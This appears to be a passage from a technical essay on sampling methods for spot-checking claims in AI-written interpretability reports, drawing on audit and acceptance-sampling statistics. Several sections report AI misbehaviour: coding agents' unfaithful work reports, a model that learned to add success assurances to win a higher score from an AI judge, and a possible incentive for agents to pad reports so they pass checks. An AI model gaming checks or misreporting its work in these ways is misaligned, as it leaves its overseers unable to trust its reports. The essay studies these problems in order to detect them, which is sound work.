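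Auditors also have rules against dismissing failures. Under ISA 530, an auditor may treat a deviation as an unrepresentative anomaly only in extremely rare cases, and only after doing extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. An item the auditor can't test counts as a deviation, just as an undecided re-test counts as a failure.

### Exact bounds after some failures

When more claims fail than the plan allows, the checker can still report an upper bound on the error rate, but it will be above the tolerable rate. The standard method comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. If *k* claims failed, the upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make so few failures even less likely. For a finite list, the bound is the largest number of wrong claims for which that chance is still above 5%.

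| Failures | Upper bound after 59 re-tests, long list | Upper bound after 51 re-tests, example report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 9 claims (4.5%) |
| 1 | 7.8% | 16 claims (8.0%) |
| 2 | 10.3% | 21 claims (10.5%) |
| 3 | 12.6% | 26 claims (13.0%) |

A report passes a plan that allows failures exactly when this upper bound is no higher than the tolerable rate, so the two calculations always give the same result.

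An example in the PCAOB standard sets a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. An auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, while two or more deviations may make that risk too high. The example does not cover a single deviation, for which the upper bound would be 7.7%. A population with a 5% deviation rate would produce one or fewer deviations in 60 items about 19% of the time. This is above the 5% to 10% risk mentioned in the same standard, so one deviation is already too many.

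The intervals given earlier for Kosmos, the AI research system, use the same method but are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Experts judged 21 of its 102 statements wrong, which gave an interval of 13.2% to 29.7%. If the true error rate were 29.7%, the chance of finding 21 or fewer wrong statements would be 2.5%, and if it were 13.2%, the chance of finding 21 or more would also be 2.5%. A one-sided upper bound allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, so it is slightly lower, at about 28%.

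Exact intervals tend to be slightly wider than necessary because the number of failures is a whole number, so the probabilities used to set the limits rarely equal exactly 5%. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a method for finite lists that makes two-sided intervals as short as possible on average. It is worth using when the checker wants both a lower and an upper bound, but for an upper bound alone, the ordinary exact calculation is already the best available.

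### Estimating the rate or deciding whether to accept

Estimating how often an agent is wrong takes more re-tests than deciding whether to accept or reject its report, because a useful estimate needs a narrow interval. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margin of error for a batch of 1,000 labelled training examples with 5% of the labels wrong. Checking 100 labels gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and checking 200 gives 2.75.

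Factory inspectors usually need only to decide whether to accept or return a delivery, and they use acceptance sampling to do so. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military could not test them all. Auditors later borrowed from this work. For example, Rohrbach (1983), in *Monetary Unit Acceptance Sampling*, derived a test for financial statements from the inspection of physical goods.

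An acceptance plan limits both kinds of wrong decision. The inspector chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then sets maximum probabilities for rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate (the producer's risk) and accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate (the consumer's risk). Between the two rates is an indifference zone, where the plan guarantees neither acceptance nor rejection.

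To find the smallest plan, the checker starts with no failures allowed and adds one at a time until some sample size meets both conditions. Suppose that a 1% error rate is good enough, 5% is unacceptable, and the risks of rejecting a report at 1% and passing one at 5% must each be at most 5%. With no failures allowed, the first condition allows at most five re-tests and the second requires at least 59. With one failure allowed, the maximum is 35 and the minimum is 93, which still conflict. The conditions first become compatible at four failures, with 181 re-tests. For a list of only 200 claims, the exact plan needs 101 re-tests, with two failures allowed.

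Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling could cut the number of checks by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. The largest savings came from inspecting items one at a time and stopping early. Plans with a fixed sample size saved less in simulated inspections of two public datasets with known errors. Under the strict settings, acceptance sampling accepted an error rate of 1% and rejected one of 3%, while the estimate had to be accurate to within one percentage point. The relaxed settings used 2%, 5% and two points.

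| Dataset and its error rate | Settings | Fixed acceptance plan | Estimating the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (6.4%) | Strict | 585 | 803 |
| CoNLL 2003 (6.4%) | Relaxed | 278 | 288 |
| IMDB (2.0%) | Strict | 682 | 992 |
| IMDB (2.0%) | Relaxed | 305 | 260 |

In the last row, the acceptance plan needed more checks than the estimate. The figures for estimating are also favourable because they assume that the true rate equals the acceptable rate. If it equalled the unacceptable rate, the estimates would need 443 to 1,993 checks. The number of checks an acceptance plan saves therefore depends heavily on the checker's assumptions and the precision required of the estimate. An acceptance plan is usually the better choice for someone with one report and one decision to make, but someone comparing several agents, or tracking one agent over time, needs the estimate.

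### From re-tests to hours

The time a spot-check takes is the sample size multiplied by the average time per re-test. Suppose that in the example report a component claim takes one hour to re-test, a connection claim three hours and a headline claim ten. Re-testing all 200 claims would take 150 + 120 + 100 = 370 hours, an average of 1.85 hours per claim. The table also shows the time needed if each re-test were a 15-minute re-run of saved code or a full day's work by a different method.

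| Goal for the example report | Re-tests | At 15 minutes each | At mixed costs | At 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out 20 or more wrong, no failures allowed | 27 | 7 hours | 50 hours | 216 hours |
| Rule out ten or more, no failures allowed | 51 | 13 hours | 94 hours | 408 hours |
| Rule out ten or more, two failures allowed | 101 | 25 hours | 187 hours | 808 hours |
| Rule out two or more, no failures allowed | 155 | 39 hours | 287 hours | 1,240 hours |
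| Re-test everything | 200 | 50 hours | 370 hours | 1,600 hours |

If each re-test takes 15 minutes, the checker should probably re-test all 200 claims, since that takes little more than a working week. At eight hours each, even the 51-claim plan takes one person about ten weeks, and the reader may have to accept a bound of 10%.

The mixed figures are averages, and the actual time depends on which claims are drawn. Each headline claim drawn in place of a component claim adds nine hours, but swapping it for an easier claim would invalidate the bound.

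Sampling saves more time on longer reports. For the example report, the 51-claim plan takes about a quarter as long as re-testing everything. For a report with 1,000 claims in the same proportions, a sample of 57 with no errors rules out an error rate of 5% or more in about 105 hours, compared with 1,850 hours for the full list.

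## What does a clean sample say about the whole report?

Suppose a checker re-tests 51 of the 200 claims in the example report and all of them pass. This is good evidence that few of the claims are wrong, since it puts the upper bound on the error rate at 4.5%. It is much weaker evidence that the report contains no serious error. If exactly one headline claim is wrong, a random sample of 51 will miss it 74.5% of the time.

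To calculate the probability that the report is sound, the reader also needs a prior, an estimate made before sampling of how likely such a report is to be sound.

### The Predictive Value of Pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how far a clean sample should raise a reader's confidence in a whole document. They assume that a document is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with a fixed number of them. A reliable document always passes. Let *p* be the prior probability that the document is reliable, and *q* the probability that an unreliable one passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document is reliable, given that it passed, is

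*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Bańka and Chudziak call this the Predictive Value of Pass. If unreliable documents always pass, *q* is 1 and the value is no higher than the prior. If they never pass, *q* is 0 and a pass proves that the document is reliable.

Suppose a reader thinks the example report is equally likely to contain no wrong claims or exactly two. By the finite-list calculation, 51 re-tests would miss both wrong claims about 55% of the time. The Predictive Value of Pass is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.554), or 64%. With the mix of re-test times used earlier, it takes about 94 hours of checking to raise the reader's confidence that the report has no wrong claims from 50% to 64%. Reaching 80% would take 100 clean re-tests, and reaching 90% would take 133.

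Whether 64% is enough depends on the stakes. If a reader gains *V* by relying on a reliable document and loses *L* by relying on an unreliable one, relying on a document that passed is worthwhile on average when the probability that it is reliable is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). That threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, but it rises to 80% when the loss is four times the gain, and 51 clean re-tests are then not enough.

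### Why longer reports pass more easily

A pass is less informative when a report has more true claims but the same number of wrong ones. Each factor in the finite-list product for *q* equals 1 − *b*/(*N* − *j*), where *b* of the *N* claims are wrong and *j* re-tests have already passed. As *N* grows, every factor moves closer to 1, so *q* rises and the Predictive Value of Pass falls.

Bańka and Chudziak simulated this with documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset that labels each claim as supported or not. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and ran 20 random audits of each. The table shows the results for five checks and a prior of 50%.

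| False claims | Claims in the document | Chance that an unreliable document passes | Predictive Value of Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.220 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.880 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.720 | 0.581 |

With two false claims, the share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94% as the documents grew, so anyone who judged quality by the pass rate would have thought the documents were improving.

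Extra checks raise the value only slowly. In documents of 80 claims with five false claims, increasing the checks from three to ten raised it from 0.550 to 0.667. With two false claims, keeping the value at 0.8 takes 5 checks in a document of 10 claims and 40 in a document of 80.

A second dataset, FEVER, gave almost identical numbers, but this adds little evidence. The dataset's labels served as the verdicts, so every check was correct and the content of the claims could not affect the result. The simulations confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how many errors real reports contain or how they are spread. Bańka and Chudziak did not test any documents written by a language model.

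The value fell much less when the number of errors grew in proportion to length. With a fifth of the claims false in every document, it fell from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80. A small fixed sample is therefore least informative for a long report that is mostly right.

### Is "no wrong claim" too strict?

Few readers expect all 200 claims to be correct, and a report with two minor errors may still be useful. Suppose instead that a report is sound if fewer than 5% of its claims are wrong, which allows up to nine errors. The unsound report that is hardest to detect then has ten errors, and it passes all 51 re-tests only 4.9% of the time.

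Under this definition a sound report can also fail, so the formula needs the chance *s* that a sound report passes:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If sound reports have two wrong claims and unsound ones have ten, *s* is 0.554 and *q* is 0.049. With an even prior, a clean sample raises the probability that the report is sound to 92%, compared with 64% under the stricter standard.

Comparing only two kinds of report is artificial, though. If sound reports had nine wrong claims and unsound ones had ten, the sample would barely help distinguish them, and the result would be 58%. A more complete prior assigns a probability to every possible number of wrong claims.

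The oldest prior, which goes back to Laplace, treats every possible number of wrong claims as equally likely. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) show in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that, under this prior, after *n* clean draws the probability that the remaining *z* items are all clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1). For the example report, this is 52/201, or 26%. But the same prior and sample give a 95% probability that fewer than ten claims are wrong, up from 5% before sampling.

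Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that such evidence only weakly supports a universal conclusion. If 100 instances have all conformed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest conforming. He thought this clashed with common sense because people usually have other reasons to expect regularity. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for such reasons by giving "every instance conforms" its own prior probability, for example one half, and spreading the rest evenly over all other possibilities. With that prior, 51 clean re-tests make it about 99% likely that all 200 claims are right.

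Haldane's prior and the one that gave 64% both start with an even chance that the report is perfect, but they differ on how many errors an imperfect report has. Under Haldane's prior, about half the claims in an imperfect report are wrong on average, so 51 passes nearly rule such reports out. Under the other prior, an imperfect report has just two wrong claims and passes the spot-check more often than not. The probability that a report has no errors therefore depends mostly on how common nearly perfect reports are, and a clean sample from one report provides little evidence about that.

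Veterinary authorities have the same difficulty in showing that a country is free of a disease. Only a perfect test of every animal could prove absence, so they choose a low threshold, the "design prevalence", and calculate the chance of finding nothing if infection were at least that common. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the probability of freedom as the chance that the disease is absent when surveillance has found none. This is the same idea as the Predictive Value of Pass.

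Foddai, Stockmarr and Boklund (2016), in *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, applied the formula to 4,109 Danish dairy herds with a prior close to 50%. They modelled tests of each herd's milk 90 days after the arrival of a persistently infected calf. If the existing test found nothing, the probability that fewer than eight herds were infected was 72.5%, but the probability that none was infected was 51.6%. A more sensitive test raised the first probability to 98.9% but the second only to 62.4%.

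### Choosing a prior

The best source for a prior would be thoroughly re-tested earlier reports by the same agent. No such record seems to exist for mechanism reports. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents' reports on work they have just done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these reports with the agents' own records. It found no false or unsupported claims in 273 reports (63%), one in 62, two in 43, and three or more in 57.

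A 63% prior that a mechanism report is flawless would be far too high, because the coding agents' reports contained only about six checkable claims each. At the error rates of 15% or more measured for claims in AI-written research, almost no first draft with 200 claims would be free of errors. Even a 50% prior is probably too high unless the author has already found and corrected most of the mistakes.

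The next table shows how 51 clean re-tests change different priors. In the middle column, a sound report has no wrong claims and an unsound one has two. In the last column, a sound report has two wrong claims and an unsound one has ten.

| Prior chance that the report is sound | After a clean sample, if sound means no wrong claims | After a clean sample, if sound means under 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
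| 10% | 17% | 56% |
| 50% | 64% | 92% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

A reader who can't defend any prior can still use the upper bound, which needs none.

### The incentive to pad

If the checker always re-tests the same number of claims, an author can improve a report's chances of passing without correcting anything. For example, if the checker re-tests 20 claims, a report with 40 claims, two of them wrong, passes 24% of the time. If the author adds 160 true but trivial claims, the report passes 81% of the time.

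Nobody seems to have measured whether agents pad reports in this way, but training them to pass spot-checks could unintentionally cause it. Yang and colleagues cite a comparable case, in which a model built to simulate software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge then gave the predictions higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

Bańka and Chudziak recommend either scaling the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the report's length. Scaling works well against this kind of padding. A checker who re-tests half of the claims passes the 40-claim report 24% of the time and the padded one 25% of the time, but has to re-test 100 claims in the padded report instead of 20. Padding is also risky for the author, since every added claim might be wrong. At an error rate of 15%, 160 new claims would add about 24 errors. The safest claims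 to add are therefore ones that are hard to get wrong, such as the shape of each array or the number of layers.

Padding a report with true claims lowers its actual error rate, so scaling the sample does not protect a standard based on that rate. If ten of 40 claims are wrong, the error rate is 25%. Adding 161 true claims brings it just below 5%, so the report now counts as sound under a 5% limit even though all ten errors remain. Splitting claims by a fixed rule and removing duplicates prevents padding by repetition, and weighting claims by importance reduces the effect of trivial ones.

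### Everything, nothing or a sample

A reader who knows the error rate may not need a sample. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the all-or-none rule that W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control, argued for in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the final product if a bad part gets through. Inspecting a part avoids an average repair cost of *k*₂ times the defect rate, so it saves money if the defect rate is above *k*₁/*k*₂. The comparison is the same for every part, so the cheapest policy is to inspect all of them or none.

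In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so testing them all wasted almost the whole $0.30 per circuit. In another, a department store could spend $0.25 checking a transaction to avoid a $500 correction. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so it made sense to check every transaction.

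The rule assumes a known and stable defect rate. A sample then gives no information about the remaining parts, because the result for one part does not change what the inspector expects of the next. Factories use control charts, which are running records of the defect rate, to check that the assumption holds. In several of the manufacturing cases that Papadakis analysed, the process did not improve enough for inspection to stop, and the firms had to keep inspecting everything.

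Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains why factories sample anyway. If the process always ran normally, a producer should accept every batch without inspection, but sooner or later something goes wrong, and sampling protects against the bad batches that follow. That protection may be worth little when the supplier has an excellent record. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, considers a supplier with three defective parts in a million. Inspecting 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000 raises the probability that the rest are fault-free only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

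The reader of a mechanism report is usually much less certain. Suppose an average re-test of the example report takes 1.85 hours, as before, and each uncaught wrong claim later wastes 20 hours. The break-even error rate is then 1.85/20, or about 9%. The reader knows that the author tried to correct the report, but considers it equally likely that 2 or 40 wrong claims remain. The table gives the expected total hours, including those lost to missed errors, if the re-tests catch every wrong claim they cover.

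| Policy | Two wrong claims | 40 wrong claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test nothing | 40 | 800 | 420 |
| Re-test everything | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Re-test 15, and the rest only if one fails | 112 | 384 | 248 |

Testing a sample first gives the lowest average in hours because it usually shows which kind of report the reader has. Someone who already knew would re-test nothing in the first case and everything in the second, for an average of 205 hours. The exact sample size matters little here, since re-testing 10 or 20 claims first would add less than six hours to the average. Similarly, in one of Hald's models for large batches, a sample half or twice the ideal size was still at least 88% as efficient.

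### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, chooses between checking and trusting. It received short financial briefs with nine figures from three companies' filings. Each brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The instructions counted a look at one line of a filing as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours (600 minutes). Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

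When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it mostly followed the all-or-none rule, looking up either nothing or all nine lines in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. Partial checks still had some value. In a separate test, a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. Lijo estimates that at error rates of 2% and 5%, one lookup would have saved a little time compared with checking nothing or everything, at most about four minutes per brief.

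When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained an error, though the true share was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true rate, none did. By the stated time values, the false assurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat such figures as unverified barely helped, since in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

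The experiment used artificial errors and only one model, which was told its costs explicitly, so people or other models might behave differently. But anyone who applies a break-even rule to an author's estimate of its own reliability takes the same risk. Lijo recommends auditing to establish the error rate before skipping any review. By the rule of three, that takes about 67 clean briefs at a break-even rate of 4.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. That would put the upper bound on its error rate at 2.1%, low enough to skip the review, but the briefs were not independent because they drew on only 20 sets of filings.

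A checker can use the same approach within a single mechanism report. In the example report, where the break-even rate is about 9%, 28 clean re-tests would put the upper bound at 18 wrong claims, or 9.0%. After about 52 hours of work, the checker could justify leaving the other 172 claims unchecked without relying on a prior or the author's word.

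## How should important claims count for more?

The error rate counts a mistake about one attention head as much as a false headline finding. Suppose ten of the 200 claims in the example report are wrong, an error rate of 5%. The weighted error rate, which is the share of all points carried by wrong claims, would be 2% if all ten were component claims (20 of the report's 1,000 points) and 30% if all ten were headline claims (300 points).

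Simple random sampling gives a loose bound on the weighted error rate. After 51 clean re-tests, the example report could still contain nine wrong claims. If all nine were headline claims, they would account for 270 points, or 27% of the total. To get the weighted bound below 5%, the checker would have to rule out two wrong headline claims, which takes 155 clean re-tests and about 287 hours with the mix of re-test times used earlier.

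The two rates also differ in company accounts. The US National Research Council's report *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes 55 audits of money owed by customers, where the median error rate was 2.4% of items but 4.0% of dollars. For 26 audits of inventory, the medians were 15.4% and 18.6%. The rates by value were higher because large items contained errors more often than small ones. In mechanism reports, important claims may likewise be wrong more often than minor ones, since experts found Kosmos's syntheses less accurate than its data analyses, and most headline claims are syntheses.

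### Sampling points instead of claims

Auditors avoid this problem by sampling dollars instead of invoices, a method now called monetary-unit sampling. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, began looking for a better sampling method in the late 1950s. He developed one with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, credits van Heerden with an earlier Dutch version that sampled guilders.

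Stringer needed a new method because standard estimates are unreliable when errors are rare. The usual margin of error depends on how much the errors in the sample vary, so a sample without errors has a margin of zero. The margin is hardly more reliable when the sample contains two small errors, because they provide no information about rare large ones. Swinamer describes a 1975 study in which Neter and Loebbecke drew samples of 100 items from four populations built from real audit data. When one item in 200 was wrong, a common type of confidence interval with a nominal level of 95.4% contained the true total only 21% to 31% of the time.

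In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar is a separate item that the auditor could draw. For a mechanism report, points of importance replace dollars. Suppose the reader of the example report sets a tolerable weighted error rate of 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 points. By the rule of three, the checker needs one draw for every 50/3.0 points, or about 16.7, which auditors call the sampling interval.

Each headline claim carries 30 points, which is more than the 16.7-point interval, so the checker re-tests all ten. The other 190 claims carry 700 points in total, and 700/16.7 gives 42 draws. The checker shuffles these claims and lays their points end to end, with each connection claim covering 10 points and each component claim 2. The checker then picks a random point in the first interval, moves along in steps of 16.7 points, and re-tests the claim at each stop. A connection claim has a 60% chance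 of selection and a component claim 12%. On average, the sample contains 24 connection claims and 18 component claims.

Together with the ten headline claims, which take 100 hours, that makes 52 re-tests and about 190 hours of work. Simple random sampling would take 287 hours.

If all 52 claims pass, at most about 3.0 × 16.7 = 50 points are wrong, so the upper bound on the weighted error rate is 5%. Each wrong headline claim would add exactly 30 points, because the checker has re-tested all ten and needs no allowance for untested ones. If one headline claim failed and all 42 draws passed, the bound would be 80 points, or 8%.

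Shuffling matters because steps of equal length can line up with a pattern in the list. Suppose five connection claims are wrong, each at the same position within its interval. The draw then hits either all five or none, and 40% of the time it hits none. Swinamer lists alternatives, such as picking a random point within each interval or picking every point at random from the whole list. With 42 independent draws from the whole list, the chance of missing all 50 wrong points is about 4%, whatever the list's order. Some claims will come up more than once, so 42 draws would cover about 35 different claims. The checker re-tests a repeated claim only once but counts the result each time it is drawn.

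### Partly wrong claims

An invoice recorded at $100 may really be for $75. Auditors call the overstated fraction, here 0.25, the taint or tainting. A claim can also be partly wrong. If a report states that removing a head cuts the right answer's lead by 2.0 logits, and a checker repeats the test and measures a cut of 1.0, the checker might record a taint of 0.5. A claim that passes has a taint of 0, and one that fails completely has a taint of 1.

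Few claims come with a natural way to score a failure between 0 and 1, so the checker needs a scale before re-testing begins. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which covers the auditing of labelled data, uses a table that gives a loss between 0 and 1 for every combination of submitted and corrected label. A similar table for mechanism reports might assign 0.5 to an effect in the right direction but of the wrong size, and 1 to an effect in the wrong direction. Without such a table, a checker could reduce the loss for an awkward failure by calling it minor.

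Stringer's bound takes the taints into account. Let *W* be the number of points in the sampled part of the list, and let *u*ₖ be the upper bound on the error rate when *k* of the *n* draws fail completely. With the taints in decreasing order, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the bound is

*W* × [*u*₀ + (*u*₁ − *u*₀)*t*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)*t*₂ + …].

The term *u*₀ is the bound for a clean sample. Each failure then adds the amount a complete failure would have added, multiplied by its taint. Auditors usually approximate *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₂ by 3.00/*n*, 4.74/*n* and 6.30/*n*.

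Suppose one of the 42 draws in the example report has a taint of 0.5 and everything else passes. The bound is then 700 × [3.00 + 0.5 × (4.74 − 3.00)]/42 = 64.5 points, so the weighted bound rises from 5% to about 6.5%. If that draw had failed completely, the bound would have risen to 7.9%.

### Is the Stringer bound too cautious?

Fifty of those 64.5 points would remain even if every draw had passed. The formula treats any error the sample missed as a complete one, even when the errors the sample caught were small. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* says that nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula, even intuitively, although simulations strongly suggested that it was safe. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) says that the formula's bound is known to fail at confidence levels below 50%, and that it was still unknown whether the bound holds at higher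 levels.

Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, measured how cautious the Stringer bound is. In simulated accounts without understatements, the nominal 95% bound was usually at or above the true total in 98% to 100% of trials. The excess was largest when errors were rare and small. With 2% of items wrong, taints between 0.1 and 0.3, and 100 draws, the Stringer bound averaged more than three times the paper's proposed bound. With 10% of items wrong, taints between 0.5 and 0.7, and 500 draws, it was only about 6% higher. But the proposed bound can't be calculated when the sample contains no errors, which is the result a checker hopes for. Its coverage also fell to 86% in some settings.

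They also simulated a version that subtracts understatements from overstatements, and its coverage fell as low as 68%. A checker has no reason to make that subtraction, because an effect that turns out larger than the report stated doesn't make up for a false claim elsewhere.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* calculates several bounds on the same invented samples of 100 draws. The table shows four of them and adds Gaffke's bound, which is newer, for comparison.

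| 95% upper bound | No errors | One taint of 0.25 | Taints of 0.25 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 2.95% | 3.38% | 4.01% |
| Multinomial | 2.95% | 2.99% | 3.15% |
| Moment | 2.95% | 1.56% | 2.39% |
| Cox and Snell | 1.18% | 1.82% | 2.48% |
| Gaffke | 2.95% | 3.23% | 3.72% |

The multinomial bound sorts taints into classes and considers every sample no worse than the observed one. It is tight, but nobody had established its true confidence level. The Cox and Snell bound starts from prior beliefs about how common and how large errors are, so its reliability depends on those beliefs. Strangely, finding a small error nearly halves the moment bound, because the method then assumes the other errors are small too. That assumption would be dangerous in a mechanism report, where one misdescribed number is weak evidence about whether a headline claim is false.

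Gaffke's bound is now the best choice for most purposes. Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005 but could not prove that it was valid. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, report that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved its validity. To compute the bound, the checker adds one imaginary complete failure to the observed taints and gives them all random weights that sum to 1, with every set of weights equally likely. The upper bound is the value that the weighted average exceeds 5% of the time. For the 42 draws with one half-wrong claim, it comes to about 8.4% of the 700 points, or 5.9% of the whole report, compared with 6.5% for the Stringer bound (6.2% with exact binomial values).

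*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared intervals for results that can be 0, ½ or 1, with samples of up to 30. Among the intervals that achieved their stated confidence level, Gaffke's was 17% to 20% shorter than the next best. For some distributions, the 95% Student's *t* interval contained the true mean only 6% of the time with five draws and 31% with thirty. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's test could be improved in some cases, but they do not yet have a generally tighter interval.

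The proof requires independent draws, so the checker should pick points at random from the whole list. Picking one point within each interval gives draws with different average taints. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) covers this case for lower bounds, which are guaranteed only to fall below the largest of those averages. By symmetry, an upper bound would be guaranteed to exceed only the smallest, but the checker needs a bound that exceeds the overall average.

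### Sampling each type separately

A simpler approach is stratified sampling, in which the checker divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) groups claims by dollar amount. In the 1975 study by Neter and Loebbecke, one estimate had a standard error of between 18% and 36% of the total when one item in 200 was wrong. Stratifying by size cut that to less than 1%. When 30% of items were wrong, the stratified estimate's standard error was between 1.1% and 3.9%. Stratifying did not fix the intervals that failed when errors were rare.

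The checker can decide how many claims to draw from each group with a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It makes each group's sample size proportional to the number of items in the group multiplied by their standard deviation. If a share *p* of the claims in a group are wrong and each carries *w* points, the standard deviation of the points lost per claim is *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). When the checker expects the same *p* in every group, the sample size should therefore be proportional to the group's total points. With 52 re-tests, the rule gives a sample of more than ten headline claims, but there are only ten, so the checker takes them all. The remaining 42 re-tests are divided into 24 connection claims and 18 component claims, the same numbers that monetary-unit sampling gives on average.

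The allocation changes if the checker expects some groups to be less reliable than others. If the checker expects 40% of connection claims and 15% of component claims to be wrong, 27 of the 42 re-tests go to connection claims and 15 to component claims. Connection claims also take three times as long to re-test. Dividing each group's share by the square root of its re-test time accounts for this and changes the split to about 22 and 20. A bad guess about the error rates makes the sample less efficient but doesn't invalidate the bound.

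After re-testing 24 connection claims and 18 component claims and finding none wrong, a checker can bound both groups together. This means finding every combination of wrong claims that would escape the whole sample at least 5% of the time, and taking the one with the most points. Here that is 21 wrong component claims and no wrong connection claims, for 42 points, or 4.2% of the report. This is better than computing a 97.5% bound for each group and adding the two, which assumes bad luck in both groups at once. That sum would allow for three wrong connection claims and 26 wrong component claims, which together carry 82 points, or 8.2%. *SemReuse* (2026), which audits database records, also pools groups of records to avoid needing a separate bound for each.

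The stratified plan, at 4.2%, does slightly better than monetary-unit sampling on the example report because it uses the exact size of each group and every claim in a group carries the same points. If the points varied within a group, the checker would have to assume that the claims with the most points were the wrong ones, and monetary-unit sampling would usually be better. Monetary-unit sampling also combines well with other methods. For example, *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) adds a way to stop early.

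### Claims have no price

An auditor can weight each item by its dollar value in the books, but claims in a report have no recorded value, so a checker has to choose the weights. *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises a 1974 article that criticised sampling plans like Stringer's because they don't apply to items without a dollar value. No study seems to have tested ways of weighting the claims in a mechanism report. Three measures of importance are plausible, but each gives the wrong weights in some cases.

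One measure of importance is the share of the behaviour that a component explains. Experiments can measure this share, but backup heads distort the result. If backups restore 70% of the effect lost when a head is removed, as in the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the head will appear to matter only 30% as much as it does. A claim worth 30 points would get 9, and its chance of selection would fall from certainty to 54%. This measure also gives no weight to claims that something plays no part in the behaviour, even though a reader may care most about such a claim, for example that a model doesn't use a patient's ethnicity.

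Another measure of importance is the number of conclusions that depend on a claim. This is easy to count because the claim list already records which claims each headline depends on. On its own, though, this measure ranks the report's main conclusion last, because nothing depends on that conclusion. An author could also raise a claim's weight by adding trivial consequences.

The third is how much a reader would lose by acting on the claim if it were false. Similarly, auditors call an error material if it would change a reasonable reader's judgement. The loss depends on what the reader plans to do. In the medical-advice case studied by Arora and colleagues, switching off one group of neurons stopped the harmful answers, although the group's label was doubtful. The label hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the intervention works. But a reader who plans to switch the group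 off in a product could rely on a wrong label and damage something else the group does, such as helping the model follow instructions.

The possible loss from a false claim is the best basis for its weight because it measures what the reader cares about, but someone has to state the decision that the report will inform. A general-purpose report may have many readers with different plans, and nobody can estimate the loss very precisely for each of 200 claims. A few coarse levels, like the 2, 10 and 30 points in the example report, are probably as precise as the weights can be.

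### When one wrong claim takes others with it

Even if each claim is weighted well on its own, a minor claim may support important ones. The following five claims come from an invented report in which head 4.1 is the only head that detects repeated names. One claim "rests on" another if the first can't stand without the second.

| Claim | Rests on | Own points | Points lost if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
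| A. Head 4.1 detects the repeated name | – | 2 | 52 |
| B. Head 4.1 passes that name to head 7.5 | A | 10 | 50 |
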